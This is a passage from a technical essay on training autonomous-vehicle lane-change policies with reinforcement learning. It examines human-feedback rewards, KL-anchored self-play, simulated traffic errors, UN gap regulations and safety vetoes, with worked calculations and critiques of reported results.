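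To test the result, the researchers measured the distance to the vehicle ahead at the start of each lane change in 1,000 simulated drives per policy. In one task, the ego vehicle had to pass a parked car. In the other, it drove among slower cars that kept to their lanes.

| Policy | Lane changes counted | Change, parked car | Change, moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to aggressive raters | Within 40 m of the vehicle ahead | +49.1% | +27.4% |
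| Fitted to conservative raters | Beyond 40 m | +6.7% | +35.5% |

Both policies moved in the direction that their raters preferred, but a designer could easily have written those preferences down. Conservative raters chose lane changes that began more than 40 metres from the vehicle ahead in over 90 per cent of cases, and aggressive raters chose shorter distances in over 85 per cent. A reward with a threshold at 40 metres would therefore reproduce most of the judgements without a neural network. The experiment shows that feedback can recover a simple preference, but it gives little evidence about courtesy or timing, the aspects of a natural lane change that are hard to put into a formula.

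The method could hardly have learned courtesy in this set-up. The reward network received the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, those of up to three vehicles ahead, and the number and average speed of cars in each lane, but not the position of any individual car behind. In the second task, no other car would have caught up with the ego vehicle, because the others could drive at no more than 72 km/h and its minimum speed was 80 km/h.

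The new reward also had few examples of unsafe or odd driving to avoid, because the raters tended to skip clips that showed odd lane changes or possible collisions. The reward it replaced had penalised crashes. The fixed network layers and IDM, which controlled the distance to the car ahead, probably prevented many collisions, but Wang, Liu and colleagues report no collision rates to confirm this.

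### Human decisions as practice material

People can also help a policy learn without changing its reward. In the CARLA experiment by Wu, Huang and colleagues, the ego vehicle had to cross from the leftmost of four lanes to the rightmost within 240 metres to leave the road. A learner that explores at random rarely completes the whole sequence of lane changes. The researchers therefore had one experienced driver do the task first, choosing an action on the keyboard every half second. They stored these decisions in the buffer of past experience that a version of DQN learned from.

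In 30 test drives, the policy trained with the human examples had no collisions. The same method without them crashed in five drives (16.7 per cent), and a policy that only imitated the human decisions crashed in seven (23.3 per cent). If the first two policies were equally safe, chance would split five crashes this unevenly about one time in twenty, so the evidence that the human examples help is moderate. The poor result for pure imitation is consistent with the tendency of errors to grow in behavioural cloning.

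Human driving examples used this way do not change the reward, so the best policy also stays the same. They can help the learner find that policy sooner, but they cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong lane change.

### How an anchor restrains self-play

An anchor does change which policy is best. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues first train a network by behavioural cloning and then freeze it. During self-play, this anchor policy looks at the same situation as the learning policy and gives its own probability for each action. Training then minimises

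loss = PPO loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The *KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(anchor ‖ policy) = Σ anchor(a) × ln[anchor(a) / policy(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose the anchor would wait with probability 0.8 and cut in with probability 0.2, while the policy has these the other way round. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83

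in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The study uses a weight λ of 0.075, so this situation adds 0.062 to the loss. If the two networks agreed exactly, it would add nothing.

A small weight can be enough because several good conventions are often possible in self-play. If the reward is the same whether merging cars wait or followers make room, even a slight penalty for departing from human behaviour will lead the cars to follow the human convention. Where the most likely action under the anchor leads to frequent crashes, the reward can outweigh the penalty.

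The program calculates the divergence in situations the policy reaches during self-play, as well as in recorded ones. This guides the policy throughout training, although the anchor is least reliable in situations unlike any in its recordings.

Some researchers reverse the order of the two networks and use KL(policy ‖ anchor), which weights each logarithm by the policy's probability instead of the anchor's.

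| Anchor cuts in | Policy cuts in | KL(anchor ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The version in the third column more heavily penalizes a policy that stops doing something people sometimes do, while the version in the last column more heavily penalizes a policy that often does something people rarely do.

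### Thirty minutes of human driving

In their June 2026 study, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues examined how much human data an anchor needs. They trained anchors on between ten minutes and 30 hours of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of nine-second scenes. The 30-minute anchor learned from 200 scenes. In each scene, it imitated only Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving, because the recordings of the surrounding cars are less precise and nobody had checked how well their drivers drove.

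Self-play then ran in the PufferDrive simulator for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table gives results on 10,000 held-out scenes. In the middle three columns, the policy drives only the ego vehicle and all other traffic follows the recording. In the last column, the policy drives every vehicle. SMART, the traffic model that predicts movements as tokens, was trained on the entire dataset and then further trained with CAT-K.

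| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
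| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third. More data made no clear difference to that rate, given the reported margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Each row of the table describes the best policy trained that way, so the table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

When the 30-minute anchor drove the ego vehicle among replayed drivers, it reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes, compared with 97 per cent for the policy trained with it. Reinforcement learning evidently corrected most of the anchor's mistakes, which may explain why so little data is enough.

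The other columns are less favourable. With the 30-minute anchor, all collisions fell only from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, while departures from the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The two add up to 3.3 per cent without the anchor and 3.4 per cent with it, although some drives may count in both. Part of the increase in road departures may come from how the study detects them, because a policy that drives as close to the edge as people do will sometimes trigger the detector. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own movements in the simulator, 0.8 per cent of drives counted as leaving the road, rising to 1.2 per cent when the movements were rounded to the nearest available action.

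A collision counts as the ego vehicle's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of it and the ego vehicle is moving towards it. This matters particularly for lane changes, because an ego vehicle that cuts in and is hit from behind is never counted as at fault. Collisions not counted as the ego vehicle's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with the 30-minute anchor. Many of these may be recorded cars running into a slower ego vehicle because they cannot brake, but the figures do not separate them from collisions caused by bad lane changes.

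Besides the 30 minutes of human driving in the anchor, the experiment used 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours, for the maps, starting positions and goals in self-play. Each vehicle's goal is within two metres of where the recorded driver ended up, so the recording usually determines whether the vehicle has to change lanes, and the policy only determines when and how. With only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent even with the 30-minute anchor.

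### Slower driving and closer resemblance to people

The anchor's clearest effect is on speed. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.99 per tenth of a second, so the policy earns more by reaching the goal sooner. Without an anchor, drives lasted 38 steps on average, and a reward of 1 at that point is worth 0.68 at the start. With an anchor, they lasted 64 steps, and the same reward is worth 0.53. The anchored policy drives more like a person but earns almost a quarter less discounted goal reward. To achieve this without an anchor, a designer would normally need to add a speed term and choose the right speed for each road.

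The average error relative to the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. From watching the drives, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that anchored policies keep longer distances, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions. They do not count these behaviours, so the evidence on cutting in is weaker than the evidence on speed.

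On Waymo's realism meta-metric, the anchor raised self-play's score from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART scored 0.755, so by this measure it imitates human driving more closely than the anchored policy, but it caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions. The realism score alone is therefore a risky basis for choosing simulated traffic.

Another result raises doubts about the main test. Policies trained only among replayed human drivers had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent among replayed drivers, lower than any anchored self-play policy, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. A policy can therefore do very well in the replay test by adapting to cars that never react. The anchored policies were not trained among such cars, which makes their results more impressive, but the test still cannot show how a real driver would respond to them.

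### Impact severity and harder scenes

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also report that anchored policies crash less severely. They measure severity by how much the impact changes the ego vehicle's velocity. In their formula, this change is 0.55 times the closing speed for two cars of equal mass, so a change of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) requires a closing speed of about 12 m/s.

| | Without anchor | With anchor |
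|---|---|---|
| Events listed | 213 | 62 |
| Mean change | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest change | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Above 1 mph | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The figures for the policy without an anchor contradict each other. Even if every collision were only just above the highest threshold it passed, the mean would be

0.233 × 6.71 + 0.383 × 2.24 + 0.326 × 0.45 ≈ 2.6 m/s

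which is well above the listed 2.10. The percentages also do not fit the listed numbers of events. They match 86 and 51 events exactly, which would mean 20 severe collisions without the anchor and one with it. The direction of the result is probably right, because a difference of that size is unlikely to be luck. The means are not reliable enough to support a claim about how much the anchor reduces the average impact.

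The researchers then tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed other paths most often. The at-fault rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. The comparable run without an anchor had a rate of 4.9 per cent, so the anchor still helped. The study reports that the margin over SMART was also unchanged, but its table lists SMART's at-fault rate as 2.7 per cent, which is within the range of the anchored policies. SMART reached the goal safely in 43 per cent of drives, compared with 93 to 95 per cent for policies whose anchor had at least 30 minutes of data.

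In the same scenes with IDM cars, the at-fault rate was 3.8 per cent without the anchor and 2.2 to 3.6 per cent with at least 30 minutes of data. The anchor seems to help more among recorded human drivers than among rule-driven cars. This would be expected if the policy learns human conventions from it and not just general caution, but the margins of error are too large to be sure.

None of this directly tests lane changes. The method for selecting hard scenes has an option to ignore paths that cross at a shallow angle, as they do in a lane change, so the set may contain few lane changes. The anchor's data also include few examples. If a driver changes lanes once every two minutes, half an hour of recordings contains fifteen. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues describe replayed and IDM cars as stand-ins for people, and say it is still an open question how far the results carry over to real roads.

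### A traffic model as the anchor

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) use a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART that they trained on the Waymo recordings and improved with CAT-K. The anchor takes in the whole scene and its history, while the policy receives only its current surroundings within 50 metres. The policy has about 65,000 parameters, one fiftieth as many as the anchor. Both choose from the same 200 short movements five times a second, so their probabilities are directly comparable.

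SPACER uses human data in two ways. It adds ln p to the reward for each action, where p is the anchor's probability for that action, and it penalises KL(policy ‖ anchor). If the anchor waits with probability 0.8 and cuts in with probability 0.2, the first term is −0.22 for waiting and −1.61 for cutting in, so a policy that maximises it always waits. The KL penalty, by contrast, is lowest when the policy also cuts in a fifth of the time. The second result is better for simulated traffic, because real drivers don't all make the most common choice.

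The experiments support this. Adding only the likelihood reward to a goal-reaching reward gave a realism score of 0.69, compared with 0.70 without it. Adding only the KL penalty raised the score to 0.73. With the KL penalty in place, the researchers could drop the goal reward and keep only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and realism reached 0.74.

In the main comparison, SPACER scored 0.741, ordinary self-play 0.710 and self-play with a small behavioural-cloning anchor 0.716. The CAT-K version of SMART scored higher than all three, at 0.766. SPACER's larger gain over ordinary self-play may come from its stronger anchor, but SPACER also differs in the direction of its KL penalty and in its extra reward. A further test suggests that the anchor's quality is not critical, since SPACER still reached 0.732 when anchored to a tiny traffic model that scored only 0.636 itself. Cornelisse,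 Hunt and colleagues also point out that pedestrians and cyclists followed their recordings during SPACER's main training, so the policy received human data from them as well as from the anchor.

SPACER's main advantage over SMART is speed. On one graphics processor, it simulates 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for SMART. SPACER could therefore provide the surrounding traffic when training a lane-change policy, using reactive drivers that were never copies of that policy.

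Chang and colleagues tested SPACER cars as traffic for 38 other planners. The planners' scores in replayed traffic agreed less with their scores in SPACER traffic than with their scores in CAT-K traffic. The researchers take this as a sign that SPACER cars react more. They may be right, but less realistic traffic would also lower the agreement, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

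They also found that the realism metric sometimes penalised reasonable driving. In one case, the recorded driver turned into a car park. The simulated car drove straight on and stayed on the road, but it received a low map score. When sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide, the metric gives higher scores to simulated cars that repeat the collision.

### An anchor from another city

Human driving differs from place to place, so an anchor can teach a policy conventions that are wrong where it will drive. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using nuPlan recordings from American cities and Singapore. A policy cloned from drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in a simulation of Boston, and in one scene it caused a head-on collision after 3.6 seconds.

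The NOMAD method starts with a policy cloned in one city and continues training it through self-play on a map of the other. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.08 anchors training to the original policy, with the networks in the same order as in the June 2026 study. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. A program generates starting positions and goals from the map, speed limits and traffic density, so adaptation needs no recordings from the new city.

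| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | 42% | 0.68 |
| Cloned in Singapore, 3,200 scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD, from Boston | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded drivers, movements rounded | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The versions with the highest goal-reaching rates scored slightly lower on realism. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without any human data reached nearly every goal but was clearly less realistic. Adding Singapore recordings to NOMAD improved the results only modestly.

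Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Drives in which the car left the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent, and drives with a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. This suggests that the Boston policy's main problem was unfamiliar road shapes, which a policy can learn from a map. The tests provide much less evidence about how the policy would deal with Singaporean drivers, because it controlled every moving vehicle. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues write that map structure alone does not capture local driving customs.

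### Which habits survive training

NOMAD's policy learned to keep right in Boston even though its anchor came from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The reward easily outweighed the anchor on this large change because driving on the wrong side so often leads to collisions and missed goals, but an unsafe habit that seldom ends in a crash is much harder to remove.

Suppose, for example, that following too closely causes one extra crash in every 100,000 simulated drives. With +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, this lowers the average return by 0.00002. Such a small loss does almost nothing to move the policy away from an anchor that follows closely, and random variation between drives would hide it. The anchor therefore has the most influence where a collision-only reward has the least, so the policy picks up human drivers' short gaps as readily as their courtesy.

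The form of the penalty can make a bad habit more persistent. If people cut in dangerously 20 per cent of the time in some situation, KL(anchor ‖ policy) is 0.88 for a policy that does so 0.1 per cent of the time and 0.83 for one that does so 80 per cent of the time. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for a big improvement in safety than for a big deterioration. SPACER uses the reverse order, KL(policy ‖ anchor), which gives the safer policy a much smaller penalty of 0.22.

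Inferred and fitted rewards pass on habits more directly. The aggressive driver in Li and Liu's simulator began lane changes about 2.6 seconds from a collision with the car ahead, and a policy rewarded for matching that driver should learn to do the same. Their data also include speeding, because some drivers exceeded the limit and the researchers accepted speeds up to 5 km/h above it. The policy of Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise learned from aggressive raters to pull out closer to the vehicle ahead.

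Choosing the drivers carefully reduces the problem. The expert drivers in Waymo's cars are probably a better model than the average motorist, whereas a traffic model such as SMART has to imitate everyone in the scene. But careful drivers may also leave longer gaps and wait longer than other people expect, so a policy anchored to them may learn to be safe without becoming easy to predict. Recordings of even the best drivers also do not show which of their habits matter. The anchor in the June 2026 study reduced the policy's speeds from very high to close to human, but those speeds may still be above the limit, since the study does not measure speeding.

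A designer who wants human timing but not human speeding has to add a limit on speed, and one who distrusts human gaps has to add a minimum gap. These are still hand-written terms, but there are fewer of them than in a fully hand-written reward, and they only have to rule out specific faults. Their weights still need care, because too large a penalty for breaking the minimum gap would stop the policy from merging in dense traffic, where people accept short gaps and adjust their speed afterwards.

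## How errors in traffic and reward become unsafe lane changes

A lane-change policy can finish every simulated drive without a collision and still be dangerous on a real road. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training makes the policy more likely to do whatever raises its return in simulation.
2. Simulated drivers brake for a car that cuts in sooner and more reliably than people do.
3. The policy therefore learns to use gaps that are too short for real traffic.
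4. Tests in the same simulator miss the problem, because the same drivers make room there too.

Each step is open to an objection, and some of the objections change how far the conclusion reaches.

### Does training find the short gaps?

Policies often fail to learn what their reward favours. The 2018 reward by Ye and colleagues made weaving the best policy on an empty road, yet their cars changed lanes about as often as human drivers. A policy that fails to learn behaviour with such a large reward might also not learn to use tight gaps, where the advantage is small.

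Short gaps are easier for the policy to find than most loopholes because it acts partly at random early in training. It often pulls out in front of other cars by accident, and IDM followers brake in time. If training doesn't correct this behavior, the policy can keep it without discovering a trick like the one the cars in Tartu found when they swerved round a red light.

Only some simulated drivers react more reliably than people. IDM cars do, but replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle, and Gigaflow made up to 5 per cent of its cars sometimes fail to detect others. Even IDM cars are worse than people at anticipating lane changes. A person who sees a car indicating or drifting towards the lane marking can slow down before it crosses, while an IDM car reacts only once the other vehicle counts as the one in front.

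IDM traffic therefore exaggerates how promptly people brake after a cut-in and leaves out how well they anticipate one. These errors don't cancel out, because an attentive driver anticipates the lane change, while a driver looking at a phone neither anticipates it nor brakes promptly. A policy trained in IDM traffic may do well among attentive drivers, but the danger comes from distracted ones.

### Fifteen metres in front of a faster car

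Suppose the ego vehicle enters the next lane at 25 m/s, 15 metres ahead of a follower travelling at 30 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second until the follower starts braking. If the follower brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop, the gap shrinks by another 5² / (2 × 3) = 4.2 metres before it matches the ego vehicle's speed.

| Follower starts braking after | Distance closed | Gap left |
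|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.2 m | 10.8 m |
| 1 s | 9.2 m | 5.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 16.7 m | None: crash |

The delays are illustrative, with 1 second representing an attentive driver and 2.5 seconds a distracted one. At this rate of braking, any delay above 2.2 seconds ends in a crash.

The same gap seems ample when the follower uses IDM. With the settings of Ozturk and colleagues, the formula gives a deceleration beyond their limit of 20 m/s², so the follower brakes at that limit and the gap shrinks by only 0.6 metres. In training, the gap behind the ego vehicle never falls below 14 metres.

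The best objection to the calculation is that a frightened driver brakes harder than 3 m/s². At 6 m/s², a follower who reacts after 2.5 seconds closes 14.6 metres and misses the ego vehicle by 40 centimetres. Another tenth of a second's delay would use up that margin. He might also swerve. So the crash in the last row is avoidable, but only by an emergency manoeuvre that the ego vehicle forced on him. If the follower had been travelling at 35 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² would not have prevented a crash even if he had reacted instantly.

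If the ego vehicle takes such a gap once every 100 km, and one follower in a hundred brakes too late, it crashes once every 10,000 km on average. Matching the American average of one police-reported crash in about 800,000 km would require that only one follower in 8,000 brake too late.

The reward decides whether the policy takes the gap once it has met such drivers. In the earlier comparison with waiting ten seconds, the four-lane reward favoured pulling out at any crash risk below about 13 per cent, or below 0.01 per cent with a crash penalty of about 13,000. Applying those limits here gives four cases:

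| | Every follower brakes at once | One in a hundred brakes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty of 1 | Pulls out | Pulls out |
| Crash penalty of 13,000 | Pulls out | Waits |

Correcting only the traffic or only the reward doesn't change the policy's behaviour. If only the traffic is corrected, more crashes occur in training, but the penalty is too small to discourage them. If only the reward is corrected, the larger penalty never applies because no crashes occur. A developer who fixes one and sees no change could wrongly conclude that what they fixed wasn't a problem.

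### When the test repeats the mistake

Developers can expose problems by testing a policy in traffic that differs from its training traffic. One policy that Lin and colleagues trained had a perfect record in the kind of traffic it trained in but crashed in about a fifth of drives in more varied traffic. The last step of the argument therefore holds only for developers who train and test in the same simulator.

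It is hard to decide which other simulated traffic to trust. Hagedorn and colleagues ranked two planners in one order, and Peng and colleagues, using a different learned traffic model, ranked the same two in the opposite order. Even agreement between simulators is not reassuring if every available one lacks drivers who brake late.

Regulators have dealt with this by asking for evidence about the simulator itself. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. It lets manufacturers use virtual tests to support approval if they also submit an assessment of how credible those tests are. Tests on a track and on public roads are still required.

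### The official minimum gap

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) contains a formula for the gap to a vehicle approaching from behind. The relevant part applies to cars that change lanes automatically after the driver switches on the indicator. A situation is critical if the approaching vehicle would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, to stay at least one second's travel behind. The car must then cancel the lane change. With both speeds in m/s, the critical distance is

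S = (v_rear − v_ego) × 0.4 + (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2 × 3) + v_ego × 1

For a follower at 30 m/s and an ego vehicle at 25 m/s, this gives 2.0 + 4.2 + 25.0 = 31.2 metres, about twice the gap in the example. Most of that distance is the final one-second margin. A driver who waits 2.5 seconds before braking would still have 14.5 metres left.

The 0.4 seconds would be a very short reaction time for a surprised driver, but the follower has had some warning. Under Regulation No. 171, the lane change begins when a front tyre touches the lane marking, and the indicator must have been on for at least three seconds by then. The regulation allows the 0.4 seconds only if the car's sensors have had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second of the sideways movement, presumably because the approaching driver could then see the car too. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds and the gap rises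 to 36.2 metres.

The official gap is safe partly because the driver changing lanes signals. Policies trained in highway-env cannot learn to signal, because none of the five actions operates an indicator, and an IDM follower would ignore one anyway.

The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, use the same 3 m/s² limit but add that the car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake at all, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent, such as when overtaking a slower vehicle. In situations the rules don't specify, the car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", which is a sensible standard but very hard to quantify.

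### Too careful to take the exit

Errors in the simulated traffic or the reward can also make a policy too timid. If following vehicles never make room, the policy learns that merging doesn't work, and if the crash penalty is large early in training, it learns not to try. Safety systems can have the same effect. Yan and colleagues tested several methods on a motorway exit in CARLA, where the ego vehicle had to move into the adjacent lane and then onto the slip road.

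| Method | Drives without a collision | Exits taken |
|---|---|---|
| Their full framework | 100% | 80.2% |
| Policy with a veto on unsafe actions | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Policy with takeover by a rule-based driver | 97.8% | 0.1% |

The first two methods collide almost equally often, but one misses more than half its exits. The rule-based driver in the last row follows IDM, which has no rule for changing lanes. That probably explains why the car hardly ever left the motorway.

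Germany made a similar complaint about the official formula, saying it required gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. It therefore proposed letting manufacturers use their own formula, provided they kept to the safety principle. The regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs lists that proposal as superseded.

Limited sensors add to the problem. Regulation No. 79 requires a car to detect vehicles at least 55 metres behind it in the next lane. If the lane looks empty, the rule assumes that a vehicle could be approaching at 130 km/h from just beyond the declared range. A car with the minimum range may then change lanes only above about 85 km/h, so it has to stay behind a truck travelling at 80 km/h. (The manufacturer may assume a lower approach speed in countries with a lower general speed limit.)

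Stopping in a live lane creates a new danger, whereas a missed exit only causes delay. Under Regulation No. 157, a car whose driver fails to respond to a request to take over must stop. If it cannot change lanes to reach a better place, it stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. A following driver at 30 m/s who reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 180 metres to stop. A policy that slows down whenever it is uncertain can create the same situation without any official fallback.

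Hesitation can make a good gap dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle signals while travelling at 25 m/s, with a follower 40 metres behind at 30 m/s, the same speeds as before. The gap is longer than the official minimum. If the ego vehicle waits five seconds before moving over, only 15 metres remain, the dangerous case in the earlier calculation. Meanwhile, the following driver may have decided that the ego vehicle would not change lanes after all, or may have slowed down to let it in, then given up and started to accelerate.

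Regulation No. 79 limits such misunderstandings by fixing the timing. The car must reach the lane marking between three and five seconds after the driver signals, cross it in one continuous movement and finish within another five seconds. Otherwise the system cancels the lane change. None of the lane-change rewards compared earlier has a term for delay after signalling.

### A limit on average risk

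Besides their limit on the expected headway cost, Huang and colleagues use a *teacher*, a policy that has already learned basic driving in a simpler motorway environment. When the headway cost in one time step exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of that training run. The threshold changes as training proceeds:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (target takeover rate − recent takeover rate)

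If the target is 5 per cent and the recent rate is 15 per cent, the threshold falls by 0.05 and the teacher steps in sooner. As the learner improves, the threshold rises and the teacher steps in less often. The learner also receives a penalty of β × ln(1/p), where β is the self-adjusting weight on the headway cost and p is the probability that the teacher would take the same action. The penalty is therefore larger for actions the teacher would rarely take. If β is 0.5, it is 0.26 for an action with a probability of 60 per cent and 1.5 for one with a probability of 5 per cent.

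The researchers trained their policies in a modified highway-env with IDM and MOBIL traffic, then tested them there and among replayed cars from the US-101 recordings. The two comparison methods in the table use the constraint without a teacher, and are trained with PPO and SAC, another standard learning algorithm.

| Method | Crashes, IDM and MOBIL | Crashes, replayed | Headway cost, IDM and MOBIL | Headway cost, replayed |
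|---|---|---|---|---|
| With teacher | 1–2% | 9% | 0.09–0.16 | 0.73 |
| PPO, constraint only | 5–6% | 15% | 0.64–0.85 | 1.08 |
| SAC, constraint only | 6–9% | 39% | 1.69–1.92 | 2.31 |

The teacher clearly helps in the familiar traffic. Replacing the adjustable threshold with a fixed takeover setting raised the crash rate to between 6 and 9 per cent. But the teacher's advantage over the nearest competitor shrinks in the replayed traffic, where a policy that simply started from the teacher's network and continued training crashed in 10 per cent of drives.

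The headway cost in the replayed traffic is at least four and a half times as high as in the familiar traffic. Training enforces the limit on average costs only among the cars it simulates. Replayed cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle, so human drivers would probably have avoided some of the crashes. The published crash rates don't separate cars that rear-ended the ego vehicle from cars it hit.

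An average can also hide rare dangers. An average cost of 0.11 per drive could come from a slightly short headway on every drive, or from a cost of 11 on one drive in a hundred and none on the others.

The teacher takes over only during training, so no component stops the policy afterward from pulling into a gap it has wrongly learned to treat as safe.

### Vetoes and the driver behind

A safety test can veto the policy's actions while the car is driving. In the baseline used by Yan and colleagues, the program tests actions from the highest Q-value down and executes the first that passes. Their framework instead uses up to eleven networks trained on different sets of actions. When the test rejects the best action, a network trained without that action selects the next one to test.

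The test asks whether the car behind could avoid a collision if the car in front braked as hard as possible. It checks the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes before a lane change. If the two cars can brake equally hard, at a deceleration a, the required distance to a faster follower is

safe distance = (v_rear² − v_ego²) / 2a + v_rear × reaction time

With a = 6 m/s² and the speeds in the example, the first part is 22.9 metres, and each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 3 metres. Yan and colleagues describe the reaction time as a human one, but they use the same symbol for the simulator's time step and list only one value for it, 0.125 seconds. If their program used that value, the veto assumed that followers react several times faster than people do.

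The next table gives the shortest gap that each rule accepts without objection when the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s.

| Rule | Follower at 30 m/s | Follower at 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Headway cost with a 1.2-second threshold | 30 m | 30 m |
| UN formula, 0.4-second delay | 31 m | 46 m |
| UN formula, 1.4-second delay | 36 m | 56 m |
| Safe distance, 0.125-second reaction | 27 m | 54 m |
| Safe distance, 1-second reaction | 53 m | 85 m |

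All of these rules would reject the 15-metre gap, so even a veto with an unrealistic reaction time is much better than none. But all except the first depend on how soon the follower brakes, and the first avoids this only by ignoring the follower's speed. A veto moves the assumption about the follower from the simulated traffic into a formula, where engineers can at least find and change it. Assuming a longer reaction time makes the veto safer but rules out more merges in dense traffic.

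A veto also doesn't help when every option is bad. In the framework by Yan and colleagues, the ego vehicle can have too little room both ahead and behind, with no safe gap in the next lane. The only permitted action is then to hold the present speed, which the program treats as safe because it has to execute something.

In the 15-metre example, the danger comes from a much faster car behind, but the tests probably contained few such cars. The other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s (about 20 km/h) and the ego vehicle could drive at up to 10 m/s, so it was usually the faster car.

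### Traffic that misbehaves on purpose

Adversarial traffic is simulated traffic in which some drivers deliberately create dangerous situations. Yan and colleagues let cars in the next lane force their way across when the ego vehicle came within a randomly chosen distance of up to ten metres. The probability of this was one in nine for an aggressive car, one in 27 for a cautious one and zero for a normal one. Each car could do it at most once per drive.

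Here are the shares of two-lane drives without a collision:

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with an ordinary reward | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| DQN with a constraint on cost | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Policy with a veto | 100% | 38.0% |
| Full framework | 100% | 92.9% |

The veto's perfect record in ordinary traffic did not predict its performance in adversarial traffic. Its safety test accounts for how hard other cars might brake, but not for a neighbouring car swerving into its lane. By the time the test treats that car as the vehicle in front, the gap may already be too short for any action to be safe.

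The full framework did much better but was far from safe. On a multi-lane road it had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4 per cent of adversarial drives, and its average speed fell from 7.3 to 6.7 m/s. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the framework's behaviour as collision-free in both training and use. The paper also reports no collisions during training in the adversarial two-lane traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the collisions in 7.1 per cent of later test drives.

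These adversaries all cut in. None follows the ego vehicle and brakes late, so a policy could handle them perfectly and still take the 15-metre gap. A designer could cover that case by giving every follower a random reaction delay, with a few long ones, but would need to know how common long delays are among real drivers. If they are too rare in the simulation, the policy learns nothing from the danger, and if they are too common, it stops merging.

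The safeguards therefore share more assumptions than their different designs suggest. The constraint and the teacher both depend on simulated traffic, the veto depends on an assumed reaction time, and the adversaries misbehave only in ways their designer thought of. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail in different situations. For example, IDM followers always brake for a merging car and replayed followers never do, so a policy that leaves safe gaps among both kinds doesn't depend on whether the driver behind brakes, though it could still fail if that driver speeds up.

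### What a crash on the road could show

The evidence for this argument comes from simulations and arithmetic. Yan and colleagues took the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, without cameras or radar, and aim to run real-world experiments in the future. Huang and colleagues used recorded traffic but did not test a car on the road. The Tartu and anchored self-play studies also tested only in simulation. None of these studies measures how often a policy trained by reinforcement learning causes a lane-change crash on a public road.

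Official crash reporting may not show whether these errors cause unsafe lane changes either. Under Regulation No. 171, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of safety-critical events, investigate whether the system was a likely cause and report at least once a year. The required annual figures include the number of such events, the distance driven and how often the system switched itself off. They don't separate lane changes from other driving or include how the software learned to drive.

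Even a detailed report of a single crash would leave the cause uncertain. Suppose an automated car changes lanes and a faster car hits it from behind. The policy may have learned to accept gaps that were too short, the sensors may have mismeasured the follower's speed, or the veto may have failed. Perhaps the follower was speeding and any careful driver would have changed lanes too.

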